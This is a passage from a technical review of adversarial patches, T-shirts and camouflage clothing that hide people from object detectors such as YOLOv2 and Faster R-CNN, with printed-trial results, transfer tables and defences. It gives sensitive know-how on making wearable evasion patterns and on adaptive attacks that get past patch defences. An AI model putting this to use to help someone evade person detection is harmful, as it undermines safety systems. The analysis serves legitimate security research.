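In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) automatically check whether the objects that Faster R-CNN reports fit their surroundings. For example, a report of a speed-limit sign may be wrong if everything else at the crossing suggests a stop sign. For every region that the detector's first stage proposes, their program combines the region's own features with features that record how the other regions and the whole scene influence it. A separate small network for each class learns to compress and reconstruct normal profiles of this kind. If the detector labels a region as a speed-limit sign but the network for that class reconstructs its profile badly, the program raises an alarm. Background also has its own network, so the check can respond when the detector misses an object.

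The table shows how well the check separated attacked regions from normal ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region has a larger reconstruction error than a randomly chosen normal region, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Stickers" are visible patterns that the researchers added to the object's surface by computer.

| Attack | VOC, region features only | VOC, full profile | COCO, region features only | COCO, full profile |
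|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, faint alteration | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Hiding, stickers | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Wrong label, faint alteration | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Wrong label, stickers | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.989 |

The check detected hiding attacks very well, but the context features added only 0.005 to 0.014. They helped much more against faint alterations that caused wrong labels. A wrong label can clash with the rest of the scene, whereas an empty stretch of pavement looks normal almost anywhere. For comparison, Li and colleagues used a simpler check based on which objects usually appear together, but it couldn't handle hiding attacks at all because it had no statistics for background.

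The region features already contain some context, since Faster R-CNN's receptive fields also grow to cover the whole image. The small gain therefore shows only that adding an explicit record of context to those features helped little. The alarm probably responds mostly to the strange appearance of the attacked region.

The check can score near 1 and still raise many false alarms. In a separate test with 1,000 altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN had mislabelled, the full check caught 54% while wrongly flagging 0.1% of normal regions. With region features alone, it caught 33%. Faster R-CNN passes on up to 300 regions per image, so a 0.1% error rate would produce a false alarm in roughly every third or fourth image.

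Li and colleagues optimised their attacks only to fool the detector, without accounting for the check. Nguyen and colleagues describe two later attacks that do account for such checks, ADC and the zero-query attack of Cai and colleagues. Both use false labels that commonly occur together, so that the altered scene still looks plausible as a whole. They compute a new alteration for each image, whereas a printed pattern is fixed, so its false labels can't be adjusted to suit every scene.

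A pattern that only hides people can leave a plausible scene, such as an empty street, so a check on which objects belong together has little to flag. That check might still respond to signs of a hidden person, such as a bicycle moving without a rider. A check based on how background typically looks can also detect a brightly patterned region that the detector has classified as background.

### Does context help or hinder a common pattern?

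Context mostly hinders someone wearing a patch, because the wearer can't change the street or the other people in it, and these may still lead the detector to predict a person. Training on many photographs can prepare a patch for typical surroundings, but not for another detector that weighs those surroundings differently. Corner patches failed on a YOLOv2 with new weights, which suggests that attacks through context depend especially closely on one network. A pattern meant to work on several detectors therefore probably has to rely on changing the wearer's own appearance.

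The wide receptive field that brings in context also lets the patch affect detection across more of the body. On the 360-pixel-tall person from the first example, a patch of 90 by 90 pixels at the centre ends 135 pixels above the feet. The receptive field of the standard YOLOv2 reaches about 283 pixels in each direction, so the patch can affect the cells at the feet. In the narrow-field version it reaches only 91 pixels, so the patch can't affect those cells and the detector could still draw a box around the legs. On the 48-pixel-tall person, the patch is within reach of every cell on the body in both versions. A narrow field should therefore help more against patches on nearby people than on distant ones.

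Saha and colleagues didn't test worn patches on their narrow version, and comparisons between ordinary detectors only weakly support the idea that smaller receptive fields make a detector harder to attack. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found two-stage detectors harder to attack and attributed this partly to their smaller receptive fields. But in their own test of DPAttack, Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, lost almost as much mean AP as YOLOv3. The search method PatchBandit also hid more objects from Faster R-CNN than from YOLOv5.

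## Controlled trials with printed patches and clothing

Unlike a digital patch, a worn pattern is changed by the printer, the cloth and the camera. The wearer also turns, bends and walks away from the camera. Printed trials measure how much of the pattern's effect remains under these conditions, and a few also test detectors that weren't used to train it.

### What printing adds

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and they change many of the others. Thys and colleagues penalised unprintable colours during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, thought that penalty was hard to balance against the rest of the loss, so they measured the colour error instead. They printed 960 colour samples on a T-shirt, photographed it with a phone and fitted a formula that predicts how each colour will look in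 the photograph. They then used the predicted colours in training.

Cameras also lose fine detail. With a weak smoothness penalty, Xu and colleagues produced a pattern that hid people from YOLOv2 in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of frames with a printed shirt. Tripling the penalty lowered the digital rate to 74% but raised the printed rate to 57%, so the pattern that works best digitally does not necessarily work best on cloth.

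Folds are harder to simulate, because a shirt bends differently with every step. Xu and colleagues filmed people in a checkerboard T-shirt and recorded where up to 128 corners of the checks moved between two frames. From these control points they calculated a thin plate spline, a formula for how far any other point on the shirt moves:

$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y + \sum_{i} c_i\, U(\lVert p_i - p\rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

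Here p is a point with coordinates x and y, and p_i is the position of control point i. Terms containing a will shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bending. One formula describes sideways movement, and another of the same form describes vertical movement. During training, the program bent the pattern in ways measured on real shirts.

Xue, He and colleagues (2020), in *3D Invisible Cloak*, simulated four effects of wearing a pattern: the curve of the body, wrinkles, the viewing angle and objects that cover part of the garment. Their patch had a success rate of 86.56% on YOLOv2 in digital photographs. Printed on clothes, it succeeded in 100% of static tests and 77% of tests with movement. The digital figure comes from the Inria photographs of many different people and the printed figures from wearers in staged scenes, so the 100% doesn't mean that printing made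 the patch stronger. YOLOv2 was the source detector, so none of these figures measures transfer to other detectors.

### What a trial must control for

A detector sometimes misses people in ordinary clothes, so a trial needs photographs of the same scene without the pattern. Xu and colleagues set the confidence threshold of their two detectors at 0.7, where both found more than 97% of people in normal clothing. In their digital tests, they counted a frame as a success only if the detector also found the ordinarily dressed person in it. A garment with a random or familiar print can replace the control patch. Distance, angle, pose and light should be the same for every garment.

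The number of frames can exaggerate how much evidence a trial provides, because frames from one video show the same person in the same place. A standard correction for this is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of frames, m is the number per video and ρ measures how alike the results within a video are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different videos) to 1 (identical). Several trials below use 192 frames per garment, 32 from each of six videos. If ρ were 0.2, those frames would hold as much information as about 27 independent ones.

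### Posters and paper dolls

Wu and colleagues began with flat posters, which don't fold. They photographed ten printed patterns at 15 locations, at two distances from the camera and two heights. Including shots without a poster, they took 630 photographs. Four of the patterns, including the patch trained on YOLOv2, had done well in digital tests. Three were controls: a white poster, the detail from the Seurat painting and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down. The other three were YOLOv2 patches, one trained with simulated crumpling, one without random distortions and one on Inria photographs instead of COCO.

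They counted full successes (no box), partial successes (a box covering less than half of the person) and failures separately.

The adversarial posters reduced detection more than the controls did, measured by both average precision (AP) and success rate, but less than the same patterns did digitally. The YOLOv2 patch lowered AP the most. The version trained on Inria was very successful on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors, so results on the source detector again predicted transfer poorly.

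Transfer varied widely between detectors. FCOS, which was not used in training, was the easiest to fool with the YOLOv2 poster. Wu and colleagues suggest that FCOS performs worse when a poster covers the centre of the body, because it scores how central each point is within an object. But the control posters also covered the centre and didn't fool FCOS, so the pattern must have contributed. At the other extreme, the posters only slightly lowered the AP of R50-FPN, a version of Faster R-CNN. In the digital test, the YOLOv2 patch had cut that detector's AP to less than half its value with a grey patch, so most of this transfer was evidently lost in printing.

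The upside-down poster had the same colours, shapes and size as the upright one but performed poorly, so the effect doesn't come merely from covering the body with a busy, colourful texture. Wu and colleagues conclude that the patch exploits specialised behaviour that the detector has learned. The result fits the false-object theory, but also any other theory in which the detector has learned features that depend on orientation.

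To find out why posters were less effective than digital patches, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls" by laying small printed patches on the people in 20 printed COCO photographs, then photographed them. This removed the effects of real bodies, outdoor light and large-format printing but kept those of the camera. YOLOv2 missed the dolls only slightly more often than it missed people with posters. Because the small prints were very accurate, Wu and colleagues attribute most of the loss in effectiveness to effects of the imaging process such as pixelation, compression and the camera's processing.

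The experiment supports that conclusion for flat patterns, but its sample of 20 photographs is small. Because the dolls were also printed, it did not fully separate the effects of printing from those of photography. It also can't show how much less effective a pattern becomes on a moving body.

### From posters to shirts

For the clothing trial, Wu and colleagues photographed a person in eight shirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. They did the same with ordinary clothing as a control, for a total of 360 photographs. Four shirts carried the YOLOv2 patch in two sizes, printed either once or repeated by reflection over the whole shirt. The other four carried patterns trained on several detectors or with simulated crumpling.

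The YOLOv2 shirts achieved full success on YOLOv2 about half the time and did not transfer well to other detectors. Each shirt appears in only 40 photographs. Even if the photographs were independent, an observed rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 65%. The larger version of the pattern worked better than the smaller one, and repeating the pattern over the shirt did not make it less effective.

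The shirts lowered AP more clearly than they hid the wearer, because the detectors often drew several fragmented boxes on one person. The poster easily fooled FCOS, but FCOS was quite robust against the shirts. Wu and colleagues think this may be because the training photographs contain clothing that resembles a patterned shirt, but little that resembles a person behind a poster. Results with flat posters therefore don't necessarily hold for clothes, even with the same pattern and detector.

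Xu and colleagues dealt with folds more successfully. The table gives success rates for their T-shirts, each tested on the detector it was trained on. For the first row, they retrained the method of Thys and colleagues on their own videos.

| Method | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
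| Xu and colleagues, without folds | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with folds | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Simulated folds helped a great deal in the trial by Xu and colleagues but made the shirts less effective in the trial by Wu and colleagues. This may be because Xu and colleagues copied their folds from real T-shirts, while Wu and colleagues used random crumpling, which they found made training harder.

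The results for the printed shirt come from 24 videos with 928 frames, in which two or three people walked together and one wore the shirt. The success rate against YOLOv2 was 64% indoors, 47% outdoors and 59% with new wearers in new places. In further tests with five other people, it was 63% for running on the spot but only 32% for sitting, which hides more of the shirt. The shirt worked at angles up to about 20 degrees from the front, but much less well at 30 degrees.

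Xu and colleagues measured transfer only digitally. On the detector not used in training, the pattern with folds succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases, the pattern without folds in 11% to 13%, and the older method in 10%. Modelling the cloth better tripled success on the detector used in training, compared with the older method, but hardly changed transfer.

They also trained one pattern on both detectors at once, giving more weight to whichever was harder to fool. Its digital success rate was 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN. Training on the average of the two losses instead gave 60% and 32%. The pattern was a compromise between the two detectors it was trained on, so these results don't show whether it would fool others.

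### Repeating textures and their transfer

A single patch on the chest is partly out of view as soon as the wearer turns. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, designed a repeating texture in which any section large enough to fill the camera's view should fool the detector. They first trained a network to generate patterns, applying the same filters at every position so that the patterns could be any size. They then optimised a small block of the network's input whose opposite edges join, so that it repeats like wallpaper, and trained on random sections, including those that crossed the joins.

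Three people wore each garment and turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, once indoors and once outdoors. The 192 frames per garment cover all viewing angles. The researchers calculated the attack success rate (ASR) with the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 and averaged it over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They also tested every shirt on detectors not used to train its pattern, producing one of the few full tables of how printed patterns transfer between detectors.

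| Shirt trained on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet | Cascade Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3% | 52.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8% | 70.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 45.3% | 0.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.7% | 23.7% | 93.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% | 69.5% |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7% | 35.9% | 87.3% | 85.5% | 83.8% | 57.5% |

A shirt with random colours scored 8.7% on YOLOv2 and 0% on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The shirt trained on YOLOv2 failed completely on three of its five unseen detectors and averaged 14% over all five. The shirt trained on Faster R-CNN averaged 66% on its five unseen detectors, although two of them, Mask R-CNN and Cascade Mask R-CNN, are closely related to Faster R-CNN.

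The direction of transfer is the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found in digital tests. The two studies used different patterns and measures, so neither direction seems to be a general property of the detectors.

The figures for YOLOv3 also depend on an adjustment that a wearer could not make. Hu and colleagues halved the size of the video frames before passing them to YOLOv3, because they had trained the pattern mainly against the part of YOLOv3 that finds medium-sized people, and the people in the videos were larger.

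The texture also worked better when more of the cloth was visible. Against YOLOv2, a skirt with the texture had a success rate of 29%, a T-shirt 77% and a dress 89%. The T-shirt was almost always successful from directly in front or behind, and least successful from the side, where little of it was visible to the camera.

### When the box is only misplaced

A year later, an overlapping group at Tsinghua University re-examined the rule for counting detections. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), Hu, Chu and colleagues covered computer models of people with patterns aimed at Faster R-CNN and varied the IoU a box needed to count as a detection. A lower threshold makes the test harder for the attacker, because even a badly fitting box then counts.

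| Pattern | ASR, IoU limit 0.01 | ASR, IoU limit 0.1 | ASR, IoU limit 0.3 | ASR, IoU limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Thys and colleagues, repeated | 69.3% | 72.3% | 75.8% | 86.0% |
| 2022 repeating texture | 1.4% | 21.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% |
| 2023 camouflage | 95.2% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The 2022 texture had a nearly perfect score at the usual IoU limit of 0.5, but Faster R-CNN drew a box overlapping the person in almost every image. In about 65% of images, the best box had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.3, which is typical of a box around a small part of the body. The high rates for Faster R-CNN in the printed transfer table may therefore include many people whom it detected but boxed badly. The zeros in that table would remain zero under a lower limit, because any box that passes at 0.5 would also pass at the lower limit.

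The 2023 pattern imitates ordinary camouflage, with irregular patches in a few fixed colours. The optimisation moved a set of coloured points, and each pixel tended to take the colour of the points near it. The program wrapped the pattern around a three-dimensional model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, deformed the clothes and rendered them from many angles. In a survey of 93 people, the camouflage scored 4.89 out of 7 for naturalness, while two ordinary designs scored 5.05 and 6.08.

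Three actors of nearly the same height wore the printed clothes and turned slowly in front of a camera 3 metres away. At an IoU threshold of 0.1, the attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN was 85.94%, compared with 99.36% in the digital test. Clothes with random camouflage scored 0%, and an adversarial version trained without deforming the clothes scored 19.27%. This is strong evidence that a printed pattern can hide people from the detector it was trained on, at least while they stand upright at close range.

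Hu and colleagues tested transfer of the camouflage only digitally. The pattern trained on Faster R-CNN scored 92.22% on Mask R-CNN and 65.11% on Deformable DETR, but 36.05% on the original DETR, 28.21% on YOLOv3 and 18.05% on YOLOv2. (The main text gives 23.26% for YOLOv3, but the full table lists that figure for the pattern trained on Deformable DETR.) The pattern trained on YOLOv3 never exceeded 28% on another detector. These results support the middle claim, that one pattern can hide most people from most unseen detectors, for models related to the source detector and for one transformer detector, but not for the YOLO versions.

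### Clothes for a moving wearer

In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) addressed changes in the wearer's pose. They built a digital model of the wearer from a short video and placed it in thousands of poses, including some not in the video. They used an image generator to produce the patterns and adjusted its starting noise until the detector missed the model in most poses. They then printed long-sleeved tops and trousers for a trial with five people.

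The printed clothes, whose pattern was trained on Faster R-CNN, had a success rate of 82% on that detector, 78% on Mask R-CNN and 65% on Deformable DETR, but a relatively low rate on SSD. The often-quoted 49.5% on YOLOv8 comes from a digital test. When the wearers moved freely, the clothes reached about 85% on the source detector, while the 2023 camouflage reached only 25%. The camouflage's earlier figure of 86% therefore depended partly on actors standing upright and turning slowly.

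Covering more of the body again made the pattern much more effective. In digital tests against the source detector, a pattern on the upper body alone succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that also covered the arms and thighs succeeded in 84%. These results are weak evidence about a patch on a shirt front, because the garment covers nearly the whole body.

The pattern is also partly tailored to its wearer. When Li and colleagues trained a texture on one person and tested it on another, success fell by 20% to 35%. They attribute the loss to differences in body shape and movement. For the printed clothes, they adapted an existing texture to each wearer. A single pattern for everybody would be closer to what the middle claim requires, but given these figures it would probably do worse.

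*AdvTiles* (2026) builds natural-looking camouflage from small tiles, optimising their patterns and arrangement separately. It reports an average attack success rate of 86.2% across several detectors, and it also describes a trial of printed clothes at different distances and angles. The average shows transfer only if the pattern wasn't trained on any of those detectors.

### Distance, angle and light

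All these garments work best at close range. The success rate of the 2022 texture on YOLOv2 fell from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres, where the pattern has about one nineteenth as many pixels as at 1.6 metres. Xu and colleagues found their T-shirt effective up to about 4 metres, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly. The 2023 camouflage stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres, and TriPatch's printed test stopped at 1.5 metres.

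Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested a wider range of patterns. They printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and at angles from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right. As distance grew, average precision (AP) for people rose from about 60% to 85%, meaning the patches hid people less well. The patches were also less effective in brighter light.

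The trial has only 18 frames per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light. Zheng and colleagues don't break these results down by patch or give AP at each distance for people without a patch. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* lists AP for 11 detectors on digital photographs without patches, and the average is 92.7%. If the detectors did about as well on people without patches in the printed trial, the patches had lost most of their effect at 9 metres. The wider benchmark tests patches on the detectors they were trained on, so distance would probably be an even greater problem for a patch that has to work on other detectors.

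Both trials by the Tsinghua group used a camera 1.3 to 1.6 metres above the ground, which gives an almost level view of the clothes. Many surveillance cameras look down at people from more than a few metres away.

### The same pattern on screen and on cloth

Few studies report both digital and printed results for the same pattern. The next table gives the success rates from those that do.

| Pattern | Detector tested | Role | Digital | Printed |
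|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | YOLOv2 | Source | 74% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | Faster R-CNN | Source | 61% | 47% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 camouflage | Faster R-CNN | Source | 99% | 86% |
| Li and colleagues, top and trousers | Faster R-CNN | Source | 98% | 82% |
| Li and colleagues, top and trousers | Mask R-CNN | Unseen | 94% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues, top and trousers | Deformable DETR | Unseen | 68% | 65% |

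Printing lowered the attack success rate on the source detectors by 13 to 17 percentage points. The clothes by Li and colleagues seem to lose no more than that on unseen detectors, but the digital and printed tests defined success differently. The digital test used an IoU limit of 0.1, while the printed test used 0.5, which makes success easier. At a limit of 0.1, the printed success rates would be the same or lower, so the true loss may be larger. The digital test also left out changes of pose.

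Results for Yan and colleagues' rebalanced patch suggest that printing can harm transfer more than it harms white-box success. On Faster R-CNN, one of the patch's source detectors, AP was hardly higher in the printed trial than in digital photographs, but on YOLOv4-tiny, which was not a source, AP rose from 6.81 to 35.10. The comparison is rough because the photographs and the video frames show different people, but the poster results for R50-FPN support the same conclusion.

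One possible reason is that a pattern often pushes scores less far below the detection threshold on an unseen detector than on the source detector. Suppose a person normally scores 0.9, and both detectors report anything above 0.5. A digital pattern lowers the score to 0.2 on the source detector and 0.45 on the unseen one, so both miss the person. If printing removes a quarter of the effect, the scores become 0.38 and 0.56, and only the unseen detector detects the person again. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the success of the printed pattern on RetinaNet, FCOS and YOLOv8 was sensitive to the confidence threshold, which would be expected if many scores lay close to it.

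The choice of source and victim detectors still affects the results more than printing does. In the 2022 trial, printed shirts scored from 0% to 90% on unseen detectors. The highest of these scores, and those of Li and colleagues, use a measure under which a person is hidden even if the detector still draws a badly fitting box. Of these trials, only the one by Wu and colleagues measured how often unseen detectors drew no box at all, and its shirts transferred poorly.

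## What resistant detectors show

A detector that resisted every pattern would refute the strong claim that one pattern can hide most people from any detector. Studies of defences are a better place to look for such a detector than transfer trials, because in defence studies the attacker usually trains the patch on the detector being tested.

### Detectors attacked with their own patches

Zheng and colleagues built a digital benchmark from 13 attack methods, 11 detectors and 11 defences. They used eight of the methods on every detector and the other five on one or two detectors, which gave 94 patches. The eight are three variants of T-SEA, two variants of the 2022 repeating texture, the method of Thys and colleagues, and two methods that produce natural-looking pictures of dogs. They tested each patch only on the detector it was trained on, so the benchmark doesn't measure transfer.

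The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people, averaged over the patches meant to hide them. The last three columns show the three most successful defences.

| Detector | No patch | Patch, no defence | Patch, PAD | Patch, NAPGuard | Patch, NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 92.23 | 4.56 | 66.88 | 57.75 | 66.56 |
| CenterNet | 92.10 | 14.66 | 69.03 | 64.00 | 71.04 |
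| SSD | 81.28 | 16.59 | 69.23 | 65.48 | 69.20 |
| YOLOv3 | 96.87 | 28.40 | 86.65 | 88.50 | 85.42 |
| YOLOv5 | 94.90 | 46.03 | 82.27 | 83.88 | 80.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.92 | 46.37 | 80.14 | 85.81 | 83.95 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.58 | 65.14 | 75.95 | 77.74 | 63.66 |
| Average of all 11 | 92.70 | 30.74 | 76.12 | 75.94 | 76.53 |

Deformable DETR was the easiest detector to fool, so it partly resisted YOLO patches in *AdvSerial* because they transferred poorly, not because it is generally robust. A transformer design alone evidently doesn't protect a detector.

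The 65.14 that makes YOLOv7 look much more robust is an average that includes the two natural-looking patches, which were weak on most detectors. An attacker would choose the most effective patch. Some of each loss also comes from covering the body, and the benchmark has no control patches to show how much.

### Recognising and removing a patch

Nine of the defences are programs that look for the patch itself, unlike the context checks described earlier, which look for objects that don't fit the scene. The program marks the suspicious area, fills it in, usually with black, and passes the picture on to an ordinary detector. The methods differ in what they look for:

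- NAPGuard is a second detector, trained to draw boxes around patches.
- SAC is a network trained to mark the individual pixels of a patch.
- PAD uses a general segmentation model to find areas that differ from their surroundings in content and texture.
- NutNet tries to reconstruct each part of the picture with a network that has learned to reproduce only ordinary images, and covers the parts that it reconstructs badly.
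- Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, meaning that their pixel values are hard to predict.

NutNet had the best average, and the lowest AP with NutNet for any patch on any detector was 55.79. The detector must therefore still have put a correct box on more than 55% of the people at its lowest confidence threshold. For the purpose of testing a patch, a detector with NutNet in front of it is a new detector, even though its weights haven't changed. None of the tested patterns hid most people from this new detector, so none meets the strong claim.

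The NutNet defense lowered average AP on pictures without patches from 92.70 to 89.41, and on YOLOv7 it did more harm than good even when patches were present. PAD, another defense, lowered AP by only 1.3 points but took about 30 seconds per image. In the printed trial, PAD also misidentified people as patches and covered them.

An attacker who knows about the defence can train a new patch against the detector and the defence together. Zheng and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks easily got past SAC and substantially weakened most of the other defences, while PAD stayed relatively robust. This may be partly because PAD is hard to attack. The researchers couldn't calculate how each pixel of the patch affects PAD's segmentation model, so they only made the patch blend in with its surroundings, and a better attack might do more damage. They argue that Jedi resists adaptive attacks because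 removing the high entropy it looks for also makes the patch worse at fooling the detector.

Adaptive attacks were more damaging in *PBCAT* (2025), where Xiao Li, Zhu and colleagues tested ten defences of this general kind on Faster R-CNN. Under a patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues, AP was 37.3 without a defence, 47.0 with NAPGuard, 57.1 with SAC and 64.4 with Jedi. Under adaptive versions of the 2022 repeating texture and the 2023 camouflage, none of the ten kept AP above 6. Both patterns cover most of a person's clothing, so removing them can't help much because it leaves little for the detector to use.

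### Do natural-looking patches escape?

Most known patches are garish and look somewhat alike, which helps a program trained on examples. Zheng and colleagues compared three such patches with the two pictures of dogs, each made by a different kind of image generator.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 73.55 | 79.21 | 68.03 |
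| Thys and colleagues | 33.89 | 52.37 | 68.36 | 74.36 | 72.32 |
| 2022 repeating texture | 44.41 | 58.75 | 72.78 | 68.20 | 80.16 |
| Dog, first generator | 73.48 | 73.47 | 83.15 | 81.26 | 80.50 |
| Dog, second generator | 71.23 | 71.42 | 84.59 | 74.01 | 81.32 |

Looking natural helped the dog patches escape recognition more than it helped them hide people. The area NAPGuard marked had an IoU of 77% with the true area of the T-SEA patches but only 11% with that of the first dog patch, and SAC hardly ever found either dog patch. But the dog patches were poor at hiding people to begin with. With every defence in the table except NAPGuard, detectors still found people better behind them than behind any of the other patches.

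Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and garish patches, although earlier work held that natural-looking patches escape because their fine detail resembles that of ordinary pictures. When they compared the patches using features from an image-recognition network, the garish ones were close together and the dog-like ones were further away. The exceptions were repeating textures trained on YOLOv2, which look nothing like a dog but were also far from the other patches and also got past NAPGuard. This supports their explanation that patches escape when these features differ from those of the garish group.

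If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on more varied examples should help. The researchers retrained three of the defences on their own collection, then tested them on patches made with two methods left out of the training, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues. SAC's AP rose from 4.17 to 71.29 on Wu's patches and from 34.27 to 64.47 on Xu's. NAPGuard improved by about 21 points on each, but the third defence, which adds "patch" to the classes a YOLO detector can report, gained only 4 points on Wu's.

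A pattern that many people wear has to be fixed in advance, and a developer who has seen it can add it to a detector's training examples. The pattern would therefore have to keep working on detectors whose developers had prepared for it.

A natural look and a strong effect can go together, as in the 2023 camouflage, but that pattern covered a whole outfit.

### Training a detector on altered images

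Adversarial training changes the detector itself. The program first alters each training photograph in a way that raises the loss, then adjusts the network's weights w to lower the loss on the altered version:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is a photograph, y its correct boxes and labels, δ an alteration, Δ the set of allowed alterations, and L the detector's loss. Finding the worst alteration exactly would take too long, so programs approximate it.

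Li and colleagues combined a very faint change to the whole photograph, of at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, with small patches on the objects. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch. To make one, the program picks a square at a random position near the centre of the object's box, divides it into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 in which a change would affect the loss most. It may change each pixel in those 32 by up to 64 steps. On a person of 50 by 150 pixels, the original square is about 45 pixels wide and its altered half covers 13% of the box. The position varies because a detector could otherwise learn to find an object's edges from the position of its patch.

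They trained Faster R-CNN this way on all 80 COCO object classes, then computed new patches and textures to attack the trained detector. The table compares it with an ordinary Faster R-CNN and with AdvOD, an older method that uses only faint changes to the whole image. The first two columns come from Inria photographs, and the last two from computer models of clothed people.

| Training | No patch | Thys and colleagues' method | 2022 repeating texture | 2023 camouflage |
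|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.8 points on Inria, but on the computer models without an adversarial pattern, AP rose from 86.4 to 92.5. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD.

The detector had never trained on textures that cover a whole outfit, so its resistance extends beyond the patches it trained on. For the repeating texture, though, part of the gain may come from better-fitting boxes, because an ordinary Faster R-CNN still drew a box on nearly everyone wearing it, but the box fitted badly. The ordinary detector drew no box at all on most people wearing the camouflage, so the rise from 0.3 to 56.4 is better evidence that the resistant detector finds people who would otherwise be missed.

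The small patches contributed little by themselves. A detector trained with patches but without the faint changes scored 35.4 under Thys and colleagues' method, no better than an ordinary detector. Adding the faint changes raised the score to 72.8. Li and colleagues added these changes partly to keep the detector from adapting too closely to patches.

The most relevant test for a common pattern used patches trained on an ordinary Faster R-CNN against the hardened one. With a T-SEA patch, the ordinary detector's AP was 31.7 and the hardened detector's was 90.9. With a natural-looking patch, the scores were 54.4 and 86.3. Almost none of the effect transferred, even though the two detectors share a design and a set of training photographs, which should favour transfer. The hardened detector also found the wearer in most frames of four videos of people in Hu and colleagues' printed clothes, though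 *PBCAT* gives no counts.

Li and colleagues also tested whether hardened detectors share a weakness. They hardened two more, the one-stage FCOS and a transformer called DN-DETR, then trained a patch on each of the three and tested each patch on the other two. AP stayed between 59.9 and 83.1, so even patches trained on hardened detectors left at least about 60% of people with a correct box at the lowest threshold. For hardened detectors, this counts against the middle claim, that one pattern can hide most people from most unseen detectors.

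Few detectors in use are likely to be hardened this way. The method needs an adversarially trained backbone, and *PBCAT* left out the YOLO family because no such backbone was available for it. The results also vary. Hardened DN-DETR scored only 16.8 under the repeating texture, and hardened FCOS 26.0 under the camouflage. On the more varied COCO photographs, patches computed separately for each picture and covering 1% to 5% of each object's box still cut the hardened Faster R-CNN's AP for people to 34.5.

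### Proofs about single objects

All these scores depend on the attacks that researchers happened to try, and a better patch could lower them. Certified defences avoid this problem. A certificate is a proof that no patch within stated limits of size and place can defeat detection of a given object in a given photograph. The proof covers any pattern inside the patch, even one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

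The first system to certify objects against hiding patches was the one Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, describe. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where there are objects. The features of the second network have a receptive field of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can reach few of them. Along each side, the number it can affect is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

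where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field, and s the distance between neighbouring features. For a patch of 32 pixels and features 8 pixels apart, that is 8. The patch can therefore affect at most 64 of the 2,304 features in a picture of 416 by 416 pixels. The network sets negative evidence for an object to zero, so the worst a patch can do is erase the positive evidence in those 64. To certify an object, a program erases it at every allowed position of the patch and checks that enough remains each time. If the second network sees an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm.

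For objects it certifies, DetectorGuard guarantees that it will either put a box on some part of the object or raise an alarm. The guarantee assumes a single patch of 32 by 32 pixels and doesn't ensure that the label will be correct. With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector and the patch on the object, the guarantee applied to 7.5% of objects in Pascal VOC photographs and 1.9% in COCO. The system raised false alarms on up to 4% of ordinary pictures.

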